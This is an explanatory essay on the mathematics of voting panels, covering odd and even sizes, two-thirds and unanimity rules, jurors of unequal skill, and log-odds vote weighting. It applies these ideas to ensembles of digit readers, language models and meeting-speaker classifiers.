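A panel can reject fewer items by using plurality, which accepts the answer with the most votes. If four programs read 3, 3, 5 and 8, the panel's answer is 3. Plurality is harder to analyse because the result depends on how the wrong votes are split among the other answers. Cornelio and colleagues found a flaw in an earlier analysis that treated the number of correct votes as independent of the largest number of votes for any wrong answer. The two cannot be independent, because each vote for the correct answer leaves one fewer for the others.

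A panel with an odd number of members can also tie under plurality voting. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges chose among three labels for 1,000 items in each of two data sets. They tied on 11 items in one set (four split 3–3–3 and seven split 4–4–1) and on four items in the other (all split 4–4–1).

### Adding two programs at once

Adding one program moves the rates one way and adding another moves them back, so the effect of adding two is less obvious. In the experiment with seven programs, going from two to four to six programs mainly raised the correct rate, while going from three to five to seven mainly lowered the error rate. The experiment with nine programs gives the size of each step.

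| Programs | Rise in correct rate (percentage points) | Fall in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 2.25 | 0.52 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.74 | 1.26 |
| 4 to 6 | 1.14 | 0.52 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 7 to 9 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Small even panels have more correct readings to gain from added programs because a few misreadings can block a correct one. It takes one misreading to do so in a panel of two and two in a panel of four. For independent programs of skill 0.95, going from two programs to four raises the correct rate from 90.25% to 98.60%. A panel of three already tolerates one misreading, so going from three to five raises the rate only from 99.28% to 99.88%.

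Small odd panels start with more errors that extra programs can remove than small even panels do. In a panel of three, any of three pairs of programs could win by agreeing on a wrong value, while a panel of two has only one pair. After two more programs join either panel, a wrong value can win only if three programs agree on it.

The nine programs support the finding on correct readings at every step, since adding two programs to an even panel raised the correct rate more than adding two to the odd panels next to it in size. Support for the finding on errors is weaker, because going from five programs to seven removed fewer errors than going from four to six, and it raised the correct rate by more than it lowered the error rate. The programs were also added in order of increasing accuracy, which makes the comparison less clear. When Lam and Suen started with the best programs instead, adding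 two to a panel of six or seven no longer helped, because the remaining programs were too weak.

Lam and Suen's theory for adding two votes assumes independence, so experiments with correlated programs test whether its results hold without that assumption. They combined seven programs that sorted 8,106 images of human chromosomes into 24 types. All seven used the same 30 measurements of each image and differed only in how they classified them. Going from two programs to four and six again mainly raised the correct rate, while going from three to five mainly reduced errors. Lam and Suen concluded that independence may be a stronger assumption than these results need.

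### Dropping a vote or counting one twice

Someone with a fixed set of programs can still choose between an odd and an even number of votes by dropping a program or counting one program's vote twice. Either change makes an odd panel more reliable but also makes it reject more digits, and either lets an even panel read more digits correctly. It makes sense to drop the weakest program or double the strongest one's vote, but which is better depends on the other programs.

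Suppose four programs have skills p₁ to p₄, from weakest to strongest. Dropping the weakest program leaves three votes, and counting the strongest program's vote twice makes five. One method succeeds and the other fails in only two patterns of right and wrong readings.

- The strongest and weakest programs are right and the middle two are wrong. Doubling gives the correct value three votes out of five, while dropping leaves it with one out of three.
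- The middle two are right and the strongest and weakest are wrong. Dropping leaves the correct value with two votes out of three, while doubling gives it only two out of five.

If the programs are independent, doubling gives more correct readings when

p₁p₄(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) > p₂p₃(1 − p₁)(1 − p₄)

If r is a program's odds of being right, p/(1 − p), this condition becomes r₁r₄ > r₂r₃. Doubling therefore works best when the strongest program is much more accurate than the middle two and the weakest is not much less accurate than they are.

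Lam and Suen tested this rule with six programs on another collection of handwritten digits. The programs' correct rates ranged from 86.05% to 98.30%, and four of them rejected some digits themselves. The two best programs made highly correlated decisions, so Lam and Suen left out panels containing both, which left nine panels of four. Doubling the strongest vote gave more correct readings in seven panels, dropping the weakest gave more in one, and the two methods tied in the ninth. The rule predicted the better method for seven of the nine panels and failed for two in which r₁r₄ and r₂r₃ were close. The choice of method made little difference, at most 0.55 percentage points.

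### The cost of an error and the cost of a rejection

Whether an odd or an even panel is better depends on how much an error costs compared with a rejection. Suppose a post office pays a person one cent to read each rejected digit and loses K cents on misdirected mail for each error. The rates for the nine programs give the following costs for 10,000 digits.

| Programs | Errors | Rejections | Cost if K = 1 | Cost if K = 3 | Cost if K = 10 |
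|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 203 | 195 | 398 cents | 804 cents | 2,225 cents |
| 8 | 140 | 288 | 428 cents | 708 cents | 1,688 cents |
| 9 | 159 | 195 | 354 cents | 672 cents | 1,785 cents |

Adding the eighth program prevents 63 errors but causes 93 more rejections, so it saves money only when an error costs more than about 1.5 cents (93/63). Adding the ninth program causes 19 more errors but avoids 93 rejections, so it saves money only when an error costs less than about 4.9 cents (93/19). At three cents per error the post office should use all nine programs, and at ten cents it should stop at eight, even though the ninth program is the most accurate.

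When voters are independent and equally skilled and there are two possible answers, adding a voter to an odd panel breaks even if the penalty for an error is exactly twice the penalty for an abstention. The new voter turns equally many right and wrong decisions into ties, which count as abstentions, so the panel abstains twice for each error it avoids. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) finds the same threshold in a general theory of learning to tell two classes apart, where the option to abstain can lower the worst-case expected penalty only if an error is penalized more than twice as heavily as an abstention. A coin toss between two answers is wrong half the time, so the average penalty for guessing is half the penalty for an error.

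The post office's threshold for adding the eighth program is lower because about two thirds of the readings that this program blocks are wrong. If there were only two possible answers, the panel could get most of these readings right by switching to the other answer. But a digit has ten possible values, so knowing that a reading is probably wrong doesn't identify the right one, and sending it to a person can be worthwhile even when an error costs less than two rejections.

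## A two-thirds rule: thresholds other than half

A panel can also cut its errors by requiring a bigger lead before it decides. Many constitutions and clubs require two thirds of the votes, and some juries must be unanimous. Suppose voters choose independently between two answers, each with skill 0.75. The panel adopts an answer only if it gets at least two thirds of the votes, and otherwise makes no decision.

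| Voters, n | Votes needed | Two thirds are right | Two thirds are wrong | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.844 | 0.156 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.738 | 0.051 | 0.211 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.633 | 0.016 | 0.352 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.831 | 0.038 | 0.132 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.756 | 0.013 | 0.231 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.679 | 0.004 | 0.317 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.834 | 0.010 | 0.156 |

Under a two-thirds rule, the chance of a correct decision falls twice and then jumps up as voters are added one at a time, and this three-step cycle repeats. Under simple majority the cycle has two steps, because ties can occur only when the number of voters is even.

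### The sawtooth

Under a two-thirds rule, a panel of four needs three votes, or 75% of its members, because two thirds of four is 2⅔ and votes come in whole numbers. A panel of five needs four votes, or 80%. A panel of six also needs four, which is exactly two thirds. Adding a fourth or fifth voter therefore raises the number of votes needed by one, but adding a sixth does not.

When an added voter raises the number of votes required, the addition can only block decisions. The panel loses a correct decision if exactly two of the first three voters are right (probability 0.422) and the fourth is wrong (0.25), so the fourth voter lowers the probability of a correct decision by 0.105. The fifth lowers it by another 0.105 in the same way. The sixth voter doesn't raise the number required and so can only add decisions. The panel gains a correct decision if exactly three of the first five are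 right (0.264) and the sixth is right too (0.75), which raises the probability by 0.198. The probability of a wrong decision also falls with the fourth and fifth voters and rises with the sixth.

*Optimizing stakes in simultaneous bets* (2020) points out that, for any threshold, adding voters raises the chance of reaching it as long as the number of votes required stays the same. The best size is therefore always one at which the next voter would raise that number. Under a two-thirds rule, panels of two, five and eight never give the most correct decisions, because one more voter would leave the number required unchanged. Tests of proportions show the same sawtooth pattern. SAS, a maker of statistical software, warns that a slightly larger sample can make such a test less likely to detect a real improvement.

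### Three, six and nine voters

Two thirds of three, six and nine are whole numbers, so comparing only panels of these sizes removes the effect of rounding. The chance of a correct decision still falls from 0.844 with three voters to 0.831 with six, then rises to 0.834 with nine.

Adding three voters to a panel of three corrects a wrong decision if exactly one of the original members is right and all the newcomers are, which has probability 0.141 × 0.422 = 0.059. It overturns a correct decision if two of the original members are right and at most one newcomer is (0.422 × 0.156 = 0.066), or if all three original members are right and no newcomer is (0.422 × 0.016 = 0.007). Accuracy therefore falls by 0.013. When the panel grows from six to nine, the gain is 0.056 and the losses are 0.046 and 0.006, so accuracy rises by 0.004.

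The same reasoning for a panel of 3m voters shows that three more raise the chance of a correct decision when

2m/(m+1) · p² > (1 − p) · (1 + 2p + mp/(2m+1))

Enlarging a panel from three voters to six raises its accuracy only if each voter's skill, p, exceeds 0.783. From six to nine, p must exceed 0.738, and the requirement falls towards two thirds as the panel grows. A skill of 0.75 lies between the first two values, so the dip lasts for only one step. At 0.7, accuracy keeps declining until the panel has 15 voters. Even at 0.75, a panel of 12 reaches only 0.842. Among panels whose size is a multiple of three, the first to beat a panel of three has 15 voters and reaches 0.852.

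### Fewer errors and fewer decisions

Two-thirds rules keep wrong decisions rare, as intended. Nine voters of skill 0.75 deciding by simple majority are right with probability 0.951 and wrong with probability 0.049. The two-thirds rule reduces the probability of a wrong decision to 0.010, but it also reduces the probability of a correct one to 0.834.

Simple majority and the two-thirds rule give different results only when the panel splits 5–4, and the five are then right three times out of four. Leaving such a split undecided is better if an error is more than four times as bad as no decision. Under the two-thirds rule, adding a ninth voter to a panel of eight turns some undecided 5–3 votes into 6–3 decisions, which are right 27 times out of 28. Stopping at eight is therefore better only if an error is more than 28 times as bad as no decision.

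Often a body can't avoid deciding, because doing nothing leaves the existing arrangement in place. In *Special majorities rationalized*, Goodin and List (2006) distinguish symmetrical rules, which require the same special majority for either answer, from asymmetrical rules, which require it only for a change. They argue that the common complaint of conservative bias applies only to asymmetrical rules, while symmetrical rules often give no verdict.

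A bias towards the status quo can be justified if most proposed changes are bad. Suppose nine voters, each right with probability 0.75, judge proposals, and only one proposal in ten is an improvement. Simple majority gives the right outcome with probability 0.951, and a two-thirds requirement for change raises this to 0.974. If half the proposals were improvements, the two-thirds requirement would lower it to 0.912. Nitzan and Paroush derive the best special majority from the initial bias towards the status quo, the voters' ability and the size of the body in *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984).

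Any fixed fraction requires a larger lead in a larger group, which is awkward because, as List notes in *What is special about the proportion?*, only the absolute margin of a majority matters in Condorcet's model. If each voter is right with probability 0.75, a three-vote lead for a change multiplies the odds that the change is right by 27, enough to outweigh prior odds of nine to one against it. Among nine voters, that lead is 6–3, a two-thirds majority, but among 99 voters it is 51–48. With 99 voters, a two-thirds rule would block the change even after a vote of 65–34.

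This is a good argument against treating two thirds as special within the model, but a weaker one against using it in practice. If 99 independent voters each had skill 0.75, about 74 of them would usually be right, and a 51–48 split would almost never happen. Someone who saw such a split would have more reason to doubt the assumed skill or independence than to trust the odds calculated from them.

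### Very large panels and unanimity

As the panel grows, the share of voters who are right settles close to their skill, so the result depends on which side of the threshold the skill lies. Fey (2001), in *A Note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Supermajority Voting Rules*, proves that the chance of a correct decision tends to 1 if skill is above the threshold and to 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, the limit is one half. (Fey's statement of the theorem prints 0 for this case, but the proof gives one half.)

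A large panel may therefore seldom decide correctly even if its voters are all better than chance. At skill 0.6 under a two-thirds rule, the chance of a correct decision is 0.60 for one voter, 0.48 for nine and 0.29 for thirty. The chance of a wrong decision also approaches zero as the panel grows, so a very large panel almost never reaches a decision.

If skill is just above the threshold, accuracy can fall a long way as the group grows before it climbs towards 1. In Fey's example, 100 voters of skill 0.673 use a two-thirds rule. They decide correctly with probability 0.5752, which is worse than one of them alone, while a panel of three would decide correctly with probability 0.749. The panel has to grow from 100 to roughly a thousand before it does better than a single member.

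Unanimity is the extreme case, a threshold of 1. Each new voter adds one to the number of votes required, so the chance of a correct decision, pⁿ, never rises as the group grows. At skill 0.75 it falls from 0.422 with three voters to 0.075 with nine. The chance of a unanimous wrong decision falls from 0.016 to about four in a million.

These figures assume that voters report what they believe. Fey points out that work in this tradition ignores what a fully rational voter would infer from knowing that a vote matters only when it changes the outcome. If a conviction needs every juror, one juror's vote matters only when all the others have voted to convict. Their agreement is evidence of guilt, so a juror who privately leans towards innocence may have a reason to vote guilty. A high threshold may therefore protect the innocent less well than the calculation suggests.

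### Newton, Pepys and the case of equality

An early example of skill equalling the threshold is a question Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton in 1693. He wanted to know which was most likely: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Each die is like a voter who is right with probability one sixth, and the threshold is one sixth of the dice. Pepys favoured eighteen dice and had a bet on the question. *Isaac Newton as a Probabilist* (Stigler, 2006) gives the chances as 0.665, 0.619 and 0.597, so six dice are the best choice.

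Each chance is one half plus a fraction of the probability of hitting the threshold exactly. Jogdeo and Samuels show in *Monotone Convergence of Binomial Probabilities and a Generalization of Ramanujan's Equation* that this fraction always lies between one third and two thirds. For Pepys's dice it is about 0.4. More dice can give more possible totals, so the probability of an exact hit shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and the chance falls towards one half.

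T. W. Chaundy and J. E. Bullard proved in 1960 that the decline never reverses. *On an identity by Chaundy and Bullard. II. More history* (2012) recounts that their result covers fair dice with any number of faces. *On the monotonicity of tail probabilities* (2020) derives similar comparisons for sums of other independent quantities whose means are whole numbers. The same decline occurs when voters of skill exactly two thirds decide under a two-thirds rule. Their chance of a correct decision falls from 0.741 with three voters to 0.680 with six and 0.650 with nine.

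Newton calculated the chances for six and twelve dice correctly, but he also gave Pepys a short argument that Stigler found to be wrong. Newton reasoned that a player with six dice wins with any six thrown, while a player with twelve dice gets nothing for a single six. This argument uses the rules of the bet but not the probability of a six, so it would apply equally to weighted dice. But if the dice show a six a quarter of the time, the order reverses, and the chance of winning is 0.822 with six dice and 0.842 with twelve. Skill, here the probability of a six, is then above the threshold, so the chance of winning tends to 1 as the number of dice grows.

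### When accuracy eventually rises at every step

Skill above the threshold guarantees that accuracy approaches its limit, but not that it does so steadily. Accuracy keeps rising and falling in a sawtooth as the group grows, although the teeth shrink. A theorem by Mattei and Garreau explains why. It concerns the chance that the average of independent random quantities with the same distribution reaches a threshold above their mean. This chance tends to 0 as the number of quantities grows. The theorem gives three conditions under which, beyond some number, each additional quantity lowers the chance.

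- Extreme values are sufficiently rare. Votes always meet this condition because their values are bounded.
- A single quantity can exceed the threshold.
- The quantity varies continuously, or else its possible values lie on an evenly spaced grid and the threshold is one of the values that it can take.

To apply this to simple majority, count a wrong vote as 1 and a right vote as 0. The panel fails to decide correctly if the average is at least one half. For skilled voters the mean is below one half, as the theorem requires, but no single vote can equal one half, so the last condition fails. Only an even panel can average exactly one half. Under a two-thirds rule the relevant share of wrong votes is one third, which a panel can equal exactly only if its size is a multiple of three.

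The proof shows why the condition matters. For large n, the chance of reaching the threshold is close to C · ρⁿ/√n, where ρ is below 1. If C stays the same from one size to the next, each added quantity multiplies the chance by roughly ρ. With yes-or-no votes, however, C depends on how far the nearest possible total lies beyond the threshold. That distance alternates between two values under simple majority and cycles through three under a two-thirds rule. The resulting changes in C repeatedly make the chance rise instead of fall as n grows.

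Under simple majority, letting voters abstain fixes this once the panel is large enough. An abstention counts as one half, so a single vote can now equal the threshold, and panels of every size can tie. Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.6, wrong with probability 0.3 and abstains with probability 0.1, and that the panel is right when it has more right votes than wrong ones. The panel's probability of being right still zigzags for one to six voters, at 0.600, 0.480, 0.666, 0.629, 0.719 and 0.711. After that, each new voter helps, and panels of seven to ten reach 0.762, 0.766, 0.798 and 0.806.

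A new voter raises accuracy by breaking a tie correctly and lowers it by turning a one-vote lead for the correct answer into a tie. Since the new voter is right twice as often as wrong, accuracy rises when ties are more than half as common as such leads. This is not the case in a panel of five, where the probability of a tie is 0.101 and that of such a lead is 0.227, but it is in a panel of seven, where the probabilities are 0.089 and 0.164. Without abstentions, an odd panel never ties, so adding one voter cannot raise its accuracy. The rarer abstentions are, the longer accuracy keeps zigzagging between odd and even sizes as the panel grows.

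Under a two-thirds rule, the effect of abstentions depends on how the panel counts them. If an answer needs two thirds of the votes cast, a right vote counts as +1, a wrong vote as −2 and an abstention as 0, and the correct answer passes when the total is at least zero. Because a single voter can contribute zero, each added voter raises accuracy once the group is large enough, provided that those who vote are right more than two thirds of the time. If an answer needs two thirds of all members, an abstention counts against the correct answer as much as a wrong vote, and the sawtooth remains.

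## Three jurors of unequal skill

When voters differ in skill, adding two of them to an odd panel can make it less accurate, even if all are better than chance. Suppose three jurors vote independently on a question with two answers, and their probabilities of being right are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their majority is right in the following cases.

- All three are right, with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324.
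- The strongest juror and exactly one of the others are right, with probability 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432.
- Only the two weaker jurors are right, with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The total is 0.792, so the panel does better than a juror picked at random, who is right with probability 0.7, but clearly worse than its best member. Berend and Sapir, in *Monotonicity in Condorcet Jury Theorem*, take this example from Ben-Yashar and Paroush, who proved that an odd panel of three or more voters, all better than chance, always beats a random member, though not necessarily its best one.

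### When two newcomers help

Two newcomers change a single voter's decision only if both vote against it. The 0.9 juror is wrong and both 0.6 jurors are right with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, while the 0.9 juror is right and both others are wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. The newcomers therefore overturn four right decisions for every wrong one they correct, and accuracy falls by 0.108.

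If the single voter has skill p and the newcomers have skills a and b, the newcomers help when (1 − p)ab > p(1 − a)(1 − b). Rearranged, this is

a/(1 − a) · b/(1 − b) > p/(1 − p)

Adding two newcomers to a single voter improves accuracy only if the product of the newcomers' odds of being right exceeds that voter's odds. A voter of skill 0.9 has odds of 9, so two equally skilled newcomers need odds above 3 each, or skill above 0.75. Two newcomers of skill 0.6 have odds of 1.5 each and a product of 2.25, so they help only a voter whose skill is below about 0.692.

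Two newcomers to a larger odd panel can change its verdict only if the panel is split by one vote. Let R be the probability that the panel is right by one vote and W the probability that it is wrong by one vote. The newcomers make the panel more accurate if the product of their odds of being right exceeds R/W. When all the existing members have the same skill, R/W equals the odds that any one of them is right.

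When skills differ, R/W is a weighted average of the members' odds of being right. If a panel of 2m+1 is right by one vote and one of its correct voters switches to the wrong answer, the panel becomes wrong by one vote. The original pattern of votes has a probability equal to the new pattern's probability times the odds of the voter who switched. There are m+1 ways to switch a voter in each right pattern and m+1 ways to arrive at each wrong one, so summing over all the switches gives R as W times a weighted average of the odds.

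Lam and Suen's condition for larger panels follows because an average cannot exceed its largest member. As Lam states it, two independent newcomers raise the panel's accuracy if the product of their odds is greater than the odds of every existing voter. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the panel of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the highest odds are 9, but R is 0.468 and W is 0.192, so R/W is only 2.44. Adding two voters of skill 0.65, whose odds have a product of 3.45, raises accuracy from 0.792 to 0.816 even though they fail the condition. Adding two voters of skill 0.6 instead lowers accuracy slightly, to 0.786.

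Adding two newcomers can raise a panel's accuracy even if both are weaker than every existing member. In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove the same condition and give the example of newcomers with skills of 0.6 and 0.65 joining voters of skill 0.7. The product of the newcomers' odds is 2.79, above each existing member's 2.33, so accuracy rises for any original panel of odd size. With three original members, it rises from 0.784 to 0.796. Adding either newcomer alone would have lowered it, even with a coin toss to settle ties.

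Berend and Sapir also consider panels with only two levels of skill, such as experienced and inexperienced judges. Adding one judge of each kind always helps, because the experienced newcomer's odds of being right equal the best on the panel and the other newcomer's odds are greater than 1, so the product of the two exceeds the best odds on the panel. Adding two inexperienced judges may not help. In Berend and Sapir's example, a majority of three experts of skill 0.9 is right with probability 0.972, and adding two judges of skill 0.6 lowers this to 0.943.

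### Panels drawn at random

Berend and Sapir show that a larger panel is never less accurate on average if the panel is chosen at random from a fixed group, every member of the group has skill of at least one half, and a coin toss settles ties. Average accuracy stays the same from each odd size to the next even size. It rises from each even size to the next odd size, unless every member has skill of exactly one half.

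For a group with skills 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the average majority-vote accuracy is 0.78 for subgroups of one or two members, 0.886 for three or four, and 0.943 for all five. A majority vote of just the three members with skill 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.972, so the full group is the best choice only for someone who cannot tell which members are more skilled.

The equality between odd and even sizes follows from dropping one member of an even panel at random, which settles a tie just as a coin toss would. A similar argument explains the rise. Start with a random panel of 2k+1 members and dismiss one at random, which leaves a random panel of 2k. The dismissal matters only if the vote was split by one and the departing member was on the winning side, an event with probability (k+1)/(2k+1) once the split has occurred. A coin then decides, and it reverses the original decision half the time.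 The larger panel is therefore more accurate by

(k+1)/(2(2k+1)) · (R − W)

averaged over all panels of that size. If every member's odds are at least 1, so is their weighted average R/W, and the difference can't be negative.

### The same average, differently spread

A small panel's average skill is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) gives the example of three voters with skills 1, 0.28 and 0.28. Their average skill is 0.52, but the majority is right only if at least one of the two weaker voters is right, which has probability 1 − 0.72² = 0.4816.

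The theorem concerns very large panels. If average skill stays at a fixed level above one half, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 however the skill is distributed, and if the average stays at a fixed level below one half, accuracy tends to 0. If the average is exactly one half, accuracy can end up anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.61. It reaches the upper end when a bare majority of the voters share all the skill equally and the rest are always wrong. With three voters, the skills are then 0.75, 0.75 and 0, and the majority is right with probability 0.5625. As the panel grows, this probability approaches 1/√e, or about 0.61.

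*On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Hoeffding, 1956) shows that an uneven spread of skill helps when the expected number of correct votes is at least the number needed for a decision. The expected number is the average skill times the number of voters, and under this condition equal skills give the lowest accuracy possible for that average. Jurors with skills 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 cast 2.1 correct votes on average and need two, so their accuracy of 0.792 is higher than the 0.784 of three jurors with skill 0.7. The panel of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 casts only 1.56 correct votes on average, and three jurors with skill 0.52 would be more accurate, at 0.530.

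In *More, better or different?*, Arrhenius and Markström (2024) omit this requirement and state the comparison for every average above one half. The panel of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 is a counterexample. Tang and Tang (2019) give the exact ranges for Hoeffding's inequalities in *The Poisson binomial distribution*. These ranges imply that a panel with an odd number n of voters needs an average of at least 1/2 + 1/(2n). This minimum is two thirds for three voters and about 0.505 for 101, so the exception matters mainly in small panels.

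Gleser (1975), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, extended the comparison to two panels that each have jurors of unequal skill. If the expected number of correct votes is at least one more than the number needed for a majority, making the jurors' skills more even cannot raise the majority's accuracy.

Arrhenius and Markström argue against reading these results as a case for diverse panels. With an average skill of 0.7, the best panel of three has skills 1, 1 and 0.1. It is always right because the two infallible members outvote the third, who contributes nothing. A more uneven panel with the same average does better because it has some stronger members, and anyone who could find such members would want more of them.

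### How close to one half the average may come

Average skill need not stay a fixed distance above one half for a very large panel to be almost always right. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, prove that accuracy tends to 1 exactly when

(average skill − 1/2) · √n

grows without limit. The average may approach one half, but more slowly than 1/√n does. The result assumes that some fixed proportion of the voters are neither nearly infallible nor nearly always wrong, which they consider true of any practical case.

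The condition compares the amount by which average skill exceeds 1/2 with the effect of chance on the share of correct votes, which shrinks like 1/√n. If the two shrink at the same rate, accuracy does not approach 1, even if every voter is better than chance. For example, 101 voters of skill 0.55 are right with probability about 0.84, and so are 10,001 voters of skill 0.505.

In one of Berend and Paroush's examples, voters join in order and the i-th has skill 1/2 + 1/i^h for all large i. If h is below one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows, even though the newest members are right barely more than half the time.

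### Weighting votes by the logarithm of their odds

Adding a few weak voters to a skilled juror makes the majority less accurate than the juror alone, but adding enough of them makes it more accurate. The 0.9 juror needs 32 colleagues of skill 0.6 to reach that point. Giving the skilled juror's vote more weight reduces the number needed.

Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand and the voters are independent. As in a panel of equals, each vote multiplies or divides an answer's odds, but now by that voter's own odds of being right. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each voter should have the weight

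w = ln(p/(1 − p))

and the answer with the greater total weight should win. Nitzan and Paroush derived this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and no other way of combining the votes is more accurate. If all skills are equal and above one half, it reduces to simple majority. A voter of skill one half has weight zero, and a voter who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so that a vote for one answer counts as evidence for the other.

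The juror with accuracy 0.9 has weight ln 9 = 2.197, and each juror with accuracy 0.6 has weight ln 1.5 = 0.405. The two weaker jurors have a combined weight of 0.811, so the 0.9 juror always decides and the panel's accuracy is 0.900. This matches the odds rule, under which two jurors outweigh a third exactly when the product of their odds exceeds the third's odds.

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that weak voters can still be useful. In a panel with skills 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, simple majority is right with probability 0.877, which is lower than the 0.9 of either strong voter alone. Under optimal weights, the two strong voters decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when the strong voters disagree. This raises accuracy to 0.927. The exact weights don't matter as long as the same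 combinations of voters win.

When votes are weighted optimally, adding an independent voter never lowers accuracy, because the optimal rule is at least as accurate as one that ignores the new voter. Accuracy rises only if the new voter's weight is large enough to reverse some decision. The table shows what happens when jurors of skill 0.6 join the juror of skill 0.9.

| Colleagues of skill 0.6 | Accuracy under simple majority | Accuracy under optimal weights |
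|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.792 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| 6 | 0.793 | 0.901 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.903 |
| 32 | 0.901 | 0.942 |

The strong juror outweighs five colleagues who all disagree, because 1.5⁵ is 7.6, which is less than 9, but does not outweigh six, because 1.5⁶ is 11.4.

The weights change if the question has more than two possible answers. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive them for language models choosing among K answers, shuffling the answer labels so that each wrong label is equally likely. The weight becomes ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)), which is zero for a voter who guesses at random. With K = 10, the 0.9 juror's weight is ln 81, and two 0.6 jurors who agree have a combined weight of ln 182, so they should overrule the 0.9 juror. Independent voters rarely pick the same wrong answer out of nine, so their agreement is much stronger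 evidence than it is with two answers. When the two weaker jurors agree, they outweigh the strong one if there are at least six possible answers.

### What it costs to misjudge the voters

All this requires knowing the voters' skills. Shapley and Grofman reply that a track record, such as standardised test results or past predictions of the next day's gold price, can often show how skilled voters are. Where no record exists, they suggest having the experts rate one another and combining the ratings with an iterative procedure. Such ratings are a weaker guide than a track record, since the experts may know one another's reputations better than their accuracy.

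An error in the weights affects accuracy only if it changes which side wins. In the panel of three, treating the 0.9 juror as a 0.8 juror does no harm, because odds of 4 still exceed the other two jurors' combined odds of 2.25. Treating both 0.6 jurors as 0.8 jurors turns the rule back into simple majority. The strong juror stands alone against the other two on 18% of questions and is right on 80% of those, so siding with the pair lowers accuracy by 0.18 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.108. Small errors usually lower accuracy only slightly, because they reverse only close decisions. When the two sides' total weights differ by 0.2, for example, the side with more weight is right only about 55% of the time.

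Short track records cause larger errors. A voter of skill 0.6 answers all five test questions correctly with probability 0.078, and putting the observed 100% into the formula then gives that voter an infinite weight. If two voters with perfect scores disagree, the formula gives no answer. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) discusses two ways to avoid this.

- Use the observed share of correct answers minus one half as the weight. It is always finite, but it gives a very strong voter too little influence.
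- Start from a prior belief about skill. If every skill from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, a voter with k correct answers out of m should have the weight ln((k+1)/(m−k+1)). Five out of five then gives ln 6, the weight of a voter of skill 0.857.

They tested these rules on simulated panels of five. On one panel, whose skills they chose to make the optimal weights especially useful, the plain log-odds estimate became the best rule after about 13 test questions per voter. When they drew each voter's skill at random, evenly between 0 and 1, that estimate needed about 60 questions on average to overtake the share-minus-half rule, and the rule with the prior beat both throughout. The second test favored the rule with the prior, because that prior matched the distribution from which the skills were drawn.

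Experiments with language models give some idea of how much weighting votes by accuracy helps in practice. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares weighted voting with simple majority, using votes that each come from a different wording of the prompt. Weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points in the 7 of 60 cases where accuracy varied most between wordings, and by an average of 1.1 points in the other 53. The weights came from the same questions used for scoring, so these figures are optimistic. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) describes estimating weights on separate data as settled practice, because weights fitted to the test questions overstate the gain.

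Ai and colleagues point out that correct answers for such a test are expensive, and they estimate accuracy from how often models agree. Three independent voters choosing between two answers illustrate the principle. Voters of skill p and q agree with probability A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so 2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The 0.9 juror agrees with each 0.6 juror 58% of the time, and the 0.6 jurors agree with each other 52% of the time. The values of 2A − 1 are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, which give (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64 for the strong juror. If the jurors are better than chance, p must be 0.9.

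Ai and colleagues report that their versions of this approach consistently beat simple majority on standard language-model benchmarks and on data from a maternal health programme. However, the approach needs many questions when voters are weak. It takes about 2,500 questions for an agreement rate of 52% to be two standard errors above the 50% expected from coin tosses. The calculation also treats all agreement beyond chance as a sign of skill, so it gives too much weight to voters who share the same mistakes.

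## Three classifiers built on one model

Voters are especially likely to share mistakes when they are built on the same model. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, used three such classifiers to estimate how much of the speaking time at city council meetings goes to the public. Each classifier labels the speakers in a recording as officials or members of the public. The three are right on 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of speakers, and their majority vote is right on 87.7%. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be right with probability 0.6257 and exactly two with probability 0.3177, so the majority would be right on about 94.3%.

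All three classifiers use Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, but give it different context. The first supplies five labelled clips from other meetings. The second supplies clips of the four speakers nearest in time in the same meeting, with labels from its own previous pass. The third supplies the speakers just before and after, with the second classifier's labels for them, so it can inherit mistakes in those labels.

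Liu and colleagues tested the classifiers on 1,761 speakers from 165 meetings in five cities, whom three research assistants had labelled by ear. The vote was only one percentage point more accurate than the best classifier. Even with a sample this large, a lead of that size would appear about one time in ten if the two were equally accurate.

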